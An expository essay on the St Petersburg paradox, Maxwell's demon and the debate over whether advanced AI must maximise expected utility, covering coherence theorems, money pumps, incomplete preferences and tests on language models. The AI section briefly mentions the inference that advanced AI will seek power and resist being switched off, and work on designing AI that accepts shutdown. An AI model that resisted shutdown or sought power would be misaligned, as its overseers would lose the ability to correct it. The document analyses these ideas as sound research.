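The repair also explained why people buy insurance. Bernoulli imagined a merchant waiting for a cargo worth 10,000 rubles in a season when 5 ships in 100 are lost. Insurance costs 800 rubles, but the expected loss is only 500, so on the old rule he should not buy it. On the new rule, he should buy it if the rest of his fortune is less than about 5,043 rubles. An insurer with more than about 14,243 rubles would also gain by selling it to him.

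Cramer had reached similar ideas in a 1728 letter, which Bernoulli quoted. He suggested that utility grows with the square root of a sum, which makes Bernoulli's version of the game worth about 2.9 ducats. He also suggested counting every prize above 2²⁴ ducats, or about 17 million, as equal to 2²⁴, which makes the game worth 13 ducats. Bernoulli found this second suggestion somewhat vague, but it was closer to a later diagnosis than his own logarithmic utility was.

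### Menger's larger prizes

In 1934, the Austrian mathematician Karl Menger argued that Bernoulli's repair works only because the prizes grow too slowly. If utility has no upper limit, for every *n* some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. Suppose the game pays that prize when the first head comes on toss *n*. With utility again equal to the base-2 logarithm, the prizes are as follows.

| First head on toss | Probability | Original prize | Its utility | Larger prize | Its utility |
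|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 3 | 256 | 8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 4 | 65,536 | 16 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 32 |

Each row now adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. It remains infinite if the prizes are reduced in proportion. Dividing every prize by a million, for example, lowers each utility by only about 20. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out that a player with logarithmic utility should prefer even a tiny fraction of such a lottery to any fixed sum.

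Bernoulli was right that money and utility are different, and his rule still gives sensible prices for the original game. But he identified only part of the error, because the same argument works if we state the prizes in units of utility.

If no outcome can have a utility above some limit *M*, the expected utility cannot exceed *M* either, since it is an average. Cramer's cap on prizes has this effect. But it is difficult to explain why there should be a limit. A limit on the usefulness of money is plausible, but the prizes could be anything the player values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of days in heaven, where there is no apparent reason for later days to be worth less than earlier ones.

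Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argues that Menger made a mathematical mistake when he counted the utility of the prizes but not the utility the player loses by paying. With logarithmic utility, that loss grows without limit as the price approaches the player's whole wealth. Bernoulli's rule therefore does set a highest price, contrary to the usual summaries of Menger. In Menger's own game, the smallest prize is more than six times the player's wealth, so paying everything for a ticket is not reckless.

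Peters is right about both points, but a small change to the game restores the absurdity. Suppose the game pays nothing unless the first 20 tosses are all tails, and pays Menger's prizes after that. The expected utility is still infinite at any price below the player's entire fortune. Under the rule, the player should therefore give up all but the last penny for less than one chance in a million of winning anything.

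Peters also gives a different reason for using the logarithm. An expected value averages over many players at once, but one person's gains and losses happen in sequence, each multiplying that person's wealth. A bet that raises wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails has a positive expected value, but one head and one tail together leave the player with 90% of the original wealth. In repeated bets like this, the average logarithm of the multiplier determines how fast wealth grows in the long run. Peters therefore reaches almost the same formula as Bernoulli without assuming anything about how useful money is. He concedes that his rule assumes repeated play, which would be unrealistic for a game like Menger's.

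Other writers blame the tiny probabilities. In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance that he will die within a day, which is similar. This leaves only the first 13 tosses of the original game, which is then worth 13 units. But any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is far less probable than 1 in 10,000, and one of these orders always occurs.

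The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is lying, since no bank could pay every possible prize. If the bank could pay at most 2⁴⁰ units, or about 1.1 trillion, the original game would have an expected value of only 41 units. This is a good reason not to pay much for a real ticket. But if a player assigns any nonzero probability to the banker's promise being genuine, the expected value is still infinite.

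Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, argues that only a limit on utility avoids the paradox and that the various solutions are disguised attempts to justify such a limit. This describes Cramer's cap well, but Buffon's rule restricts probabilities and would work without any limit on utility. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps unlimited utilities and uses infinite numbers of different sizes, so that a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much as playing. This makes infinite gambles easier to compare, but it still gives the game an infinite value. Three centuries after Nicolaus Bernoulli's letter, there is no agreed explanation of why hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play.

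### A being that sorts molecules

Maxwell's demon also seems to offer unlimited gains, in energy. According to the second law of thermodynamics, heat does not flow by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Engines need a difference in temperature, so a ship cannot power itself by cooling the sea around it. Physicists also state the law as a rule that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Entropy measures, roughly, how many arrangements of the molecules would look the same from outside.

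In 1871, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being "whose faculties are so sharpened that he can follow every molecule", as Norton quotes him in *The Worst Thought Experiment*. A wall with a small door divides a box of gas into two halves at the same temperature, but in each half some molecules move faster than others. The being opens the door to let fast molecules pass to the right and slow ones to the left, so the right side heats up and the left cools. An engine could run on the temperature difference until it disappeared, and the being could then start over. A light enough door takes almost no work to move, so the being seems to get work for nothing.

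Maxwell wanted to show that the second law is only statistical. If a box contains 10 molecules moving at random, they are all in the left half about once in every 1,024 times we look. With 100 molecules, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰, and a thimbleful of air contains more than 10¹⁹. The law is therefore extremely reliable for objects we can see, but not exact. Physicists later observed small departures from it, as in the random motion of tiny particles suspended in water.

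Maxwell's own conclusion was surprising but true, so in Quine's terms his version is closer to a veridical paradox. Physicists reject the conclusion that some device could exploit departures from the second law of thermodynamics to produce work indefinitely. To defend the law, they had to explain what would stop the demon.

### From measuring to erasing

Earman and Norton (1998), in the first part of *Exorcist XIV*, trace how early work on random fluctuations led to a proposal by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard in 1929. Szilard imagined a box that contains a single molecule and stays at the temperature *T* of its surroundings:

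1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box.
2. It finds out which half the molecule is in.
3. It turns the partition into a piston that the molecule can push into the empty half.
4. When the molecule has the whole box again, the demon starts over.

For one molecule, pressure times volume equals *kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. As the volume slowly doubles from *V*/2 to *V*, the molecule does work on the piston equal to the integral of *kT*/*v* with respect to the volume *v*, which is *kT* ln 2. The energy comes from the surroundings as heat. At 20 °C, each cycle gives about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule would take about 3.6 × 10²⁰ cycles. Even this tiny amount of work per cycle would violate the second law.

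Szilard concluded that the second step must produce at least enough entropy to cancel the gain. In 1951, the physicist Léon Brillouin explained how this might happen if the demon uses light. Inside a box at a uniform temperature, heat radiation looks the same in every direction, so the demon cannot see molecules by it. It needs a torch bright enough to stand out against this background, and absorbing the torch's light creates more entropy than the sorting removes. Brillouin's calculation covers only one way of finding a molecule, but many people took it to show that every measurement must create entropy.

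In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM who was studying how much heat computers must produce, argued that erasing one bit, which means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. This is now called Landauer's principle. We can see why by storing the bit in another one-molecule box, with the molecule on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. We can erase the bit without checking it by removing the partition and pushing the molecule into the left half. This reverses the expansion in Szilard's engine, so it takes at least as much work as the engine provides. Checking the bit first would not help, because we would then have to store the result and erase that too.

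Landauer also saw that some measurements need not increase entropy, as *On Landauer's principle and bound for infinite systems* (2017) explains. In 1982, his colleague Charles Bennett used this to give a new account of the demon. If measurement need not increase entropy, Szilard and Brillouin had attributed the increase to the wrong step. But the demon must record what it finds, and its memory must be erased before the cycle is complete.

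| Step | Work gained, at best | Demon's memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the partition | 0 | Blank |
| Record the molecule's side | 0 | Left or right |
| Let the molecule push the piston | *kT* ln 2 | Left or right |
| Erase the record | −*kT* ln 2 | Blank |

By the last step, the molecule could be anywhere in its box, so its position no longer helps the demon reset the record. The net work over the full cycle is at most zero. A demon with a large blank memory could produce work without erasing anything until the memory was full.

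Antoine Bérut and colleagues published a test of Landauer's principle in 2012. They placed a glass bead, about two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water and used a laser to create two neighbouring traps for it, which represented 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead towards one side, and raised the barrier again, so that the bead usually ended up in the same trap wherever it had started. They recorded the bead's path and used it to calculate the heat released. As they slowed the erasure down, the average heat fell towards *kT* ln 2 and levelled off there.

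### Earman and Norton's objection

Many physicists now regard the paradox of Maxwell's demon as settled. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) describes the demon's "birth, life, and death". The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton disagree, arguing in the second part of their paper (1999) that answers based on information fail, whether those answers follow Szilard or Landauer.

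Earman and Norton's objection is a dilemma about whether the demon and the gas together form an ordinary thermal system, to which the second law applies. If they do, the demon must fail, but only because we assumed the law at the outset. Norton calls this the "sound" horn. If they do not, we need a new physical principle to show that the demon fails, supported by evidence that does not come from the second law. This is the "profound" horn, and Earman and Norton do not think anyone has supplied such a principle.

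Szilard in effect made a Moorean shift. He was more confident of the second law than of the premise that measurement need not produce entropy, so he rejected the premise. But Bennett could hold the law just as firmly and attribute the entropy to erasure instead, so confidence in the law does not show which of them was right.

Some possible demons don't seem to process information. In 1912, the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski considered a trapdoor with a weak spring, meant to let molecules through in one direction only without measuring anything or keeping records. It fails because a door light enough for a molecule to push open is also light enough to shake with heat, so it keeps opening at random and letting molecules back. The same worry applies to Szilard's piston, which a single molecule must be able to move. Bennett's answer could cover the trapdoor only if we counted its movements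 as a kind of memory, which seems forced.

Bennett replied in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* (2003). He accepted that Landauer's principle is in a sense a consequence or restatement of the second law, but maintained that it still helps to explain why the demon fails. This seems reasonable for Szilard's engine. If we already accept the law, it is useful to know which step must offset the work the engine extracts, and Bennett's account identifies that step more precisely than Brillouin's. But his account gives someone who doubts the second law no new reason to believe it.

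The experiment with the bead does not settle the dispute either. The bead and the water around it are an ordinary thermal system, so the result is what we would expect from the second law. It is good evidence that erasing a bit in such a system releases heat, but it does not show that erasure is what defeats every possible demon. Physicists still disagree about whether measurement is responsible. Kastner (2025) argues that it is in the preprint *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure*.

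### What the two cases add to the four questions

Both cases suggest that we can test a diagnosis by correcting the premise it blames and seeing whether a new version of the argument still works. Menger accepted Bernoulli's correction and then built a game that led to the same kind of conclusion. Bennett showed that Szilard's engine still needs explaining if measurement produces no entropy, and the trapdoor raises a similar problem for Bennett's own explanation.

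People relied on expected value outside the St Petersburg game, so Bernoulli exposed a shared error. He showed that his rule and the old one nearly agree when the possible gains are small compared with a person's wealth, so the error did little harm in those cases. This near agreement also helps explain why the old rule was persuasive. Whether Maxwell's demon exposed a shared error depends on which assumption is blamed. The belief that the second law is exact was widespread, and Maxwell was right to challenge it. But engineers had not been relying on the assumption that measurement or erasure could be done without dissipating energy, so correcting it left existing engines as they were.

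The thought experiment is persuasive because we picture the demon outside the gas, with no temperature or moving parts of its own. Szilard, Bennett and Norton would all agree that the demon must be a physical thing and that the story leaves out what happens to it. They disagree only about which omission matters. We can therefore understand why an argument is convincing before we know exactly where it fails.

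An incomplete explanation of the error behind a paradox can still lead to a useful correction. Economists largely ignored Bernoulli's paper for more than a century, but expected utility later became a standard tool in economics. Landauer's principle sets a lower limit on the heat computers produce when they erase data, and it led Bennett and others to study computations that erase nothing.

The St Petersburg game led to its solution more directly than Maxwell's demon did. Bernoulli said that the game had inspired his theory, and Cramer devised his own version of the theory to solve the paradox, so there is little doubt that the paradox led to expected utility. The demon led directly to Szilard's claim about measurement, which most physicists have since abandoned. Landauer was working on computers when he found the principle that replaced Szilard's claim, and Bennett later made that principle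 the standard answer to the demon.

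## The argument that advanced AI must maximise expected utility

Daniel Bernoulli introduced expected utility to explain what a gamble is worth to a particular person. Some writers on AI use it to predict how advanced systems will behave. They reason that an agent that does not maximise expected utility can lose things it values and get nothing in return, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would not let this happen.

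The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007, and again in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the argument. Writing in 2023 as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, he reconstructs it roughly as follows:

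1. There are theorems which imply that, unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if some set of utilities and probabilities fits its choices, even if the agent never calculates them. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who would never put a price on a life, but who saves as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. His spending will still look as if he valued each life at some consistent number of dollars.

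Yudkowsky's conclusion is more cautious than line 3. He offers expected utility as an "interim answer" to the question of what a very capable machine would look like to us, at least approximately and barring special cases. But writers who accept line 3 often infer that advanced AI will seek power and resist being switched off, so it matters whether the argument works.

### Circular preferences and inconsistent prices

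The simplest argument for the first premise is a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to an agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. Yudkowsky's example is a diner who is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion.

| Offer | Slice after accepting | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | 0 cents |
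| Pineapple instead, for 1 cent | Pineapple | 1 cent |
| Onion instead, free | Onion | 1 cent |
| Mushroom instead, free | Mushroom | 1 cent |

The diner ends up with the original slice and one cent less. In Omohundro's version, which Arbital's *Coherence theorems* also uses, a person with circular preferences among three cities wastes money on taxis. Any consistent ranking of the toppings would prevent the loss, so the argument does not show which topping the diner should like best.

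An agent needs consistent rates of exchange as well as a ranking to avoid every loss. Yudkowsky describes a trader, Alice, who values apples and oranges.

| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice bought two oranges for four apples each, then sold one for two apples and the other for three. She has lost three apples, whatever an orange is worth to her. This could not happen if she always traded at rates consistent with a single set of values, and we could then express those values in one common unit, which is all "utility" means here.

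### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences among gambles are consistent with maximising expected utility. They called a gamble with known probabilities a lottery, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery too. In the table, *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* is the lottery that gives *X* with probability *p* and otherwise gives *Z*.

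| Axiom | What it requires for all lotteries *X*, *Y* and *Z* |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, or *Y* at least as much as *X*, or both |
| Transitivity | If it likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, then it likes *X* at least as much as *Z* |
| Independence | If it prefers *X* to *Y*, then it prefers *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* to *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z* whenever 0 < *p* < 1 |
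| Continuity | If it prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, then it prefers some mixture of *X* and *Z* to *Y*, and prefers *Y* to some other mixture of *X* and *Z* |

According to the theorem, we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The diner violates transitivity. Someone who would not accept any risk of death, however small, for a dollar violates continuity. The dispute is mostly about completeness, although it seems the least objectionable of the four.

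Many people violate independence. In a version of an experiment named after the French economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million (1A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (1B). But most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million (2B) to a 50% chance of $1 million (2A). Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. The first preference requires

*u*($1 million) > 0.9 × *u*($5 million),

and the second requires

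0.45 × *u*($5 million) > 0.5 × *u*($1 million).

Doubling both sides of the second line gives 0.9 × *u*($5 million) > *u*($1 million), which contradicts the first. No utility function fits both preferences, whatever value it assigns to the extra $4 million.

Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump. A switch is set to A, and someone will toss a coin. The player gets nothing if it lands heads, and gets 1A or 1B, depending on the switch, if it lands tails. Before the toss, the choice is between 2A and 2B, so the player pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the choice is now between 1A and 1B, so the player pays another cent to move the switch back to A. Leaving the switch alone would have given the same gamble and saved two cents.

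This pump works only if the player has the two preferences and doesn't expect to change the switch back. A player who did expect to would see that the first cent was wasted and keep it. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs.

### What the cited theorems establish

Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. He checked the results that writers cite for the first premise and found that none implies it.

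| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not give the first premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences fit expected utility if they satisfy certain axioms | Nothing about agents that violate the axioms losing anything |
| Dutch book arguments | Bets can guarantee a loss to someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability | It limits beliefs, not preferences |
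| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Nothing about preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the coherence argument, and Yudkowsky names it as the real argument behind his examples. But the theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, two of the four properties that the coherence argument is supposed to show advanced AI will have, so it cannot establish them.

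Money-pump arguments could supply the missing step, but they rely on further premises about how agents plan and what they remember. Thornley thinks one of these premises is probably false for advanced AI.

### An agent with a gap in its preferences

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Suppose it has no preference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. If we add a dollar to either pot, it will prefer that pot, which shows that it was indifferent. Suppose instead that it has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. It may still have no preference after we add a dollar to the egg. The agent then has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

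Having to choose between the egg and the album doesn't mean the agent must prefer one or value them equally. It could pick one arbitrarily, then choose arbitrarily again when the extra dollar is added.

Let *A* be the egg, *A*⁻ the egg with a small scratch, and *B* the album. The agent prefers *A* to *A*⁻ but does not rank *B* against either. Suppose a utility function *u* represented these preferences. Since the agent prefers neither *A* to *B* nor *B* to *A*, *u*(*A*) = *u*(*B*). For the same reason, *u*(*A*⁻) = *u*(*B*). It follows that *u*(*A*) = *u*(*A*⁻), but the preference for *A* over *A*⁻ requires *u*(*A*) > *u*(*A*⁻), so no utility function can represent these preferences.

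This agent faces a trap that Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent has *A* and can swap it for *B*. If it does, it can then swap *B* for *A*⁻.

| First choice | Second choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep *A* | None | *A* |
| Swap for *B* | Keep *B* | *B* |
| Swap for *B* | Swap for *A*⁻ | *A*⁻, when it could have had *A* |

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but together they leave it with a scratched egg instead of a perfect one. Unlike the diner, who prefers to make every swap, this agent can also refuse without going against its preferences. Thornley proposes a rule that if the agent has turned down an option, it will not later choose anything it likes less. Having given up *A*, the agent refuses *A*⁻ and keeps *B*. Since it did not prefer *A*⁻ to *B*, following the rule does not go against its preferences.

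Thornley also argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up *A* only if some later option is no worse than *A*, so the rule always leaves it something to choose. The rule also never makes the agent take an option *Z* instead of an option *Y* that it prefers to *Z*. The rule would forbid *Y* only if *Y* were worse than *A*, and then, by transitivity, *Z* would also be worse than *A* and the rule would forbid it too.

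Thornley narrowed the rule after a reader found a problem with it. Suppose an agent chooses a lottery ticket over $10, and the ticket loses. If someone then offers it $9, the original rule requires it to refuse, because $9 is worse than the $10 it turned down. The revised rule applies only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice, so the agent can take the $9.

Other rules do worse. In 2019, the AI researcher John Wentworth suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers. This avoids the trap above, but the agent can miss out on improvements. Suppose it could swap *A* for *B* and then *B* for *A*⁺, an egg with an extra dollar. It would refuse the first swap because it doesn't strictly prefer *B* to *A*, so it would never reach *A*⁺.

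### Replies to Thornley

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the cited theorems are real and clearly relevant to coherent agents. He compared Thornley's title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because some voting systems do not meet the theorems' assumptions. He also doubted that the writers Thornley quotes believe every advanced AI must maximise expected utility exactly, since an AI could violate the axioms in some trivial matter that never comes up.

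Habryka is right that the title invites misunderstanding, but this does not defend the first premise against Thornley's objection. Thornley claims that an agent can have incomplete preferences without pursuing a dominated strategy in any situation, which is a stronger claim than that such situations are rare.

Yudkowsky replied by trying to derive the theorem that Thornley says does not exist from the complete class theorem and a money-pump argument. He argued that circular preferences lead to a loss, and that a trader can also exploit an agent that cannot compare two goods. The agent has no preference either way, so it should not object if the trader swaps them in whichever direction completes a money pump. But an agent following Thornley's rule does object when a swap would leave it with something worse than it has already given up.

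Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which avoids dominated strategies only because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that we can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete. His own agent is different because it prefers *A* to *A*⁻.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers a more careful money pump for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). In Chang's trap, the agent may refuse a swap, so its preferences do not force it to lose. Gustafsson tries to construct a pump that does force it. As Thornley summarises it, the argument has four steps:

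1. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, so swapping *B* for *A*⁻ is rational.
2. Making both swaps is irrational, because it leaves the agent with *A*⁻ when it could have had *A*.
3. An irrational series of choices contains at least one irrational choice, so the first swap must be irrational.
4. An agent must therefore take *A* whenever the alternative is a later choice between *A*⁻ and *B*.

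Gustafsson uses this last requirement to build a series of trades in which every losing step is compulsory. Thornley's rule conflicts with the first step, since it makes what the agent may choose depend on what it gave up earlier. Gustafsson was also arguing about what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about advanced AI. To use his money pump to support that prediction, we would need to show that advanced AI will ignore the options it has passed up. That seems doubtful, because remembering them is useful and Thornley's rule prevents losses.

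The requirement in the fourth step is also odd in itself. Suppose someone has no preference between an apple and a banana. They can have the apple now, or go to another table with a banana and a bruised apple. On Gustafsson's view, they must take the apple now, because at the other table they might choose the bruised one. But they could go there and take the banana.

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so if his argument for completeness fails, those arguments do not apply to agents with gaps either. Thornley's defence on transitivity assumes that agents know in advance which trades they will face, and he later became less sure that this is reasonable when predicting advanced AI. If an agent doesn't know this, and it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* but has a gap between *A* and *C*, someone may be able to exploit it. The agent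 might pick *C* over *A*, then pay a cent to get *B* and another to get *A*, which it could have had for nothing.

Another reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences and a memory of its past choices behaves much like one with complete preferences. If it has turned down *B* for *A*, it will refuse anything worse than *B*. From outside, it may look as though it picked a utility function at random at the start and followed it. Thornley thinks the agent could take a very long time to start behaving this way and might never do so. For example, it may still have no preference between *A* and an improved version of *B*.

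### Whether gaps waste opportunities

Wentworth changed his mind about incomplete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that such preferences do lead to dominated strategies. They treat an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members have different utility functions and must all agree to a trade. The members can sometimes do better by making a contract in advance.

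Suppose a committee has two members and will get one of two offers, each with probability one half. The first offer gives one member 3 units of utility and takes 1 from the other. The second does the reverse. If the committee decides when the offer arrives, the member who would lose will veto it. But if the members agree beforehand to accept either offer, each can expect to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1 unit. An agent that always refuses therefore passes up a plan that is better by every standard it has. *Why Not Subagents* concludes that the committee would keep improving its contract until, with probability 1, it no longer had strong gaps in its preferences.

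Sami Petersen disputes this conclusion in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, also from 2023. He calls an agent invulnerable if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic. An unexploitable agent's preferences never force it into a sure loss. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each point, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable given its preferences, then excludes any that was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. In Chang's trap, *B* and *A*⁻ both look acceptable after the first swap, but the plan that ends in *A*⁻ was worse than keeping *A*, so the agent excludes it.

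He proved several results about agents that use this rule or a simpler version of it. He requires an agent's preferences to contain no cycle in which it likes every option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next, but he does not require the preferences to be transitive.

| How the agent plans | Result |
|---|---|
| It ignores the future | Its preferences never force it into a sure loss when there is no uncertainty |
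| It picks an acceptable plan at each step and may reconsider | It never follows a dominated plan, provided the probability of an event does not depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
| It predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards | It never follows a dominated plan, even without that condition |
| It picks a plan and sticks to it | It never follows a dominated plan |

The first result needs only the simpler version, which ignores earlier plans. But Petersen also shows that this version can fail for an agent that reasons backwards, so remembering earlier options makes a difference for such an agent.

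We can apply his approach to the committee. At the start, it has four plans.

| Plan | First member's expected gain | Second member's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the first | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the second | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both | 1 | 1 |

Accepting both is better for each member than refusing both, so the agent rules out refusing both. But the members disagree about the other three plans, and the agent can still choose any of them. The agent avoids the waste that Wentworth and Lorell describe without ranking every pair of plans.

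Petersen also considers whether an agent that uses his rule for long enough will end up acting as if its preferences were complete, which he calls trammelling. He argues that this will not happen if the agent knows what choices may arise, because its later choices only carry out a plan it picked freely. He compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but it could just as well have chosen the water. For an agent that does not know what choices may arise, he proves that gaps in its preferences can close only if new options appear. Even then, the number of options it cannot compare limits how many gaps can close.

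A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that this merely moves the trammelling to the start. In the committee example, an agent that would have refused each offer separately now accepts at least one because of a plan it made beforehand. Petersen proved that gaps need not lead to dominated strategies. How much practical difference the remaining gaps make is a separate question, which matters to people who hope to use incomplete preferences to design AI that accepts being shut down.

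Other philosophers have questioned whether expected utility is the right standard. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales argued that the simple argument from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails, but that the way it fails helps show how to model advanced AI. Earlier, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield pointed out that incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life and argued for revising decision theory to cover them.

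Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, and that engineers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but do not fit a single utility function. The question is still open, however. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2024) presents a new puzzle about choice under uncertainty for agents with incomplete preferences and asks whether it shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

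### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The AI researcher Rohin Shah made a different objection in 2018. He argued that the conclusion of the coherence argument, even if true, tells us nothing about how an AI will behave. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Let *h* be a complete history of the world, and define

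*U*(*h*) = 1 if the creature does in *h* exactly what it would in fact do in each situation, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

The creature maximises *U* by twitching. We can define a function like this for any agent, so knowing that an AI maximises some utility function rules out no behaviour, including harmless behaviour.

This is consistent with the proof that no utility function represents an agent with a gap between the egg and the album, because that proof concerned utilities of the egg and the album themselves. If we assign utilities to histories, getting a scratched egg after turning down a perfect one is a different outcome from getting a scratched egg at the start, so we can give them different values. The same applies to circular preferences. As Thornley points out, someone who pays to change vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla is wasting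 money if they care about flavours, but perhaps not if they enjoy that sequence of trades.

The coherence argument therefore depends on what an agent's preferences are about. If they can be about entire histories, the conclusion is true of every agent and can't be used to predict what any of them will do. If they are about things like eggs and money, the conclusion could be informative, but Thornley's agent is a counterexample to the first premise. A defender can make the argument more substantial by choosing a resource that a particular AI needs, such as energy or money, and asking whether the AI wastes it. But that requires knowing more about the AI than that it is advanced.

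### A pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks Shah's objection overlooks how likely each kind of behaviour is, which is what matters. Even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits what an AI does, the AI still has a reason to change its actual preferences if they conflict with one another.

In her example, an assistant buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to $7 a week to add morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The person now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at first, and cannot attend the morning classes. The assistant probably wants its user to have both a good membership and money but weighs them inconsistently, although it might have wanted exactly that sequence of deals. If it notices that it is giving money away, it has a reason to weigh membership and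 money more consistently.

Grace suggests that such pressure could act through agents revising their own preferences, through designers or a selection process favouring coherent agents, or through coherent agents outcompeting others. She thinks the result would usually be a less wasteful version of the original agent that pursues its goals more effectively. An agent that starts out caring about money is more likely to become better at getting money than to start valuing a particular series of twitches.

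AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions for this pressure to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, risk losing enough to bother with it, respond to that risk by becoming more coherent, and be able to change its preferences. The pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace notes that humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still make the inconsistent choices in Allais's experiment.

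This argument is more plausible than the one Thornley reconstructs because it needs only a tendency, not a theorem. But it does not apply equally to every departure from expected utility. Grace gives the example of a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, and suggests that it will probably settle on a price of about twelve. The creature would presumably rather pay ten than fifteen, yet the lower price does not make it prefer buying to not buying, so it has a preferential gap rather than true indifference. Thornley's rule would protect it from money pumps without making it settle on one price. It may settle on one for other reasons, such as simplicity, but the risk of exploitation is a better reason to expect AI to lose circular preferences than to expect it to close all its preferential gaps.

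### Tests on language models

Researchers have started to measure how well the preferences of existing AI systems fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) showed language models pairs of short descriptions of possible states of the world, drawn from a set of 500, and asked which state they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They varied the order of the options and looked for utilities that would predict the answers.

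The fit was better in more capable models. Circular preferences became rarer, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. The utility a larger model appeared to give a lottery was also closer to the average of the utilities of its outcomes, which is the value expected utility theory requires.

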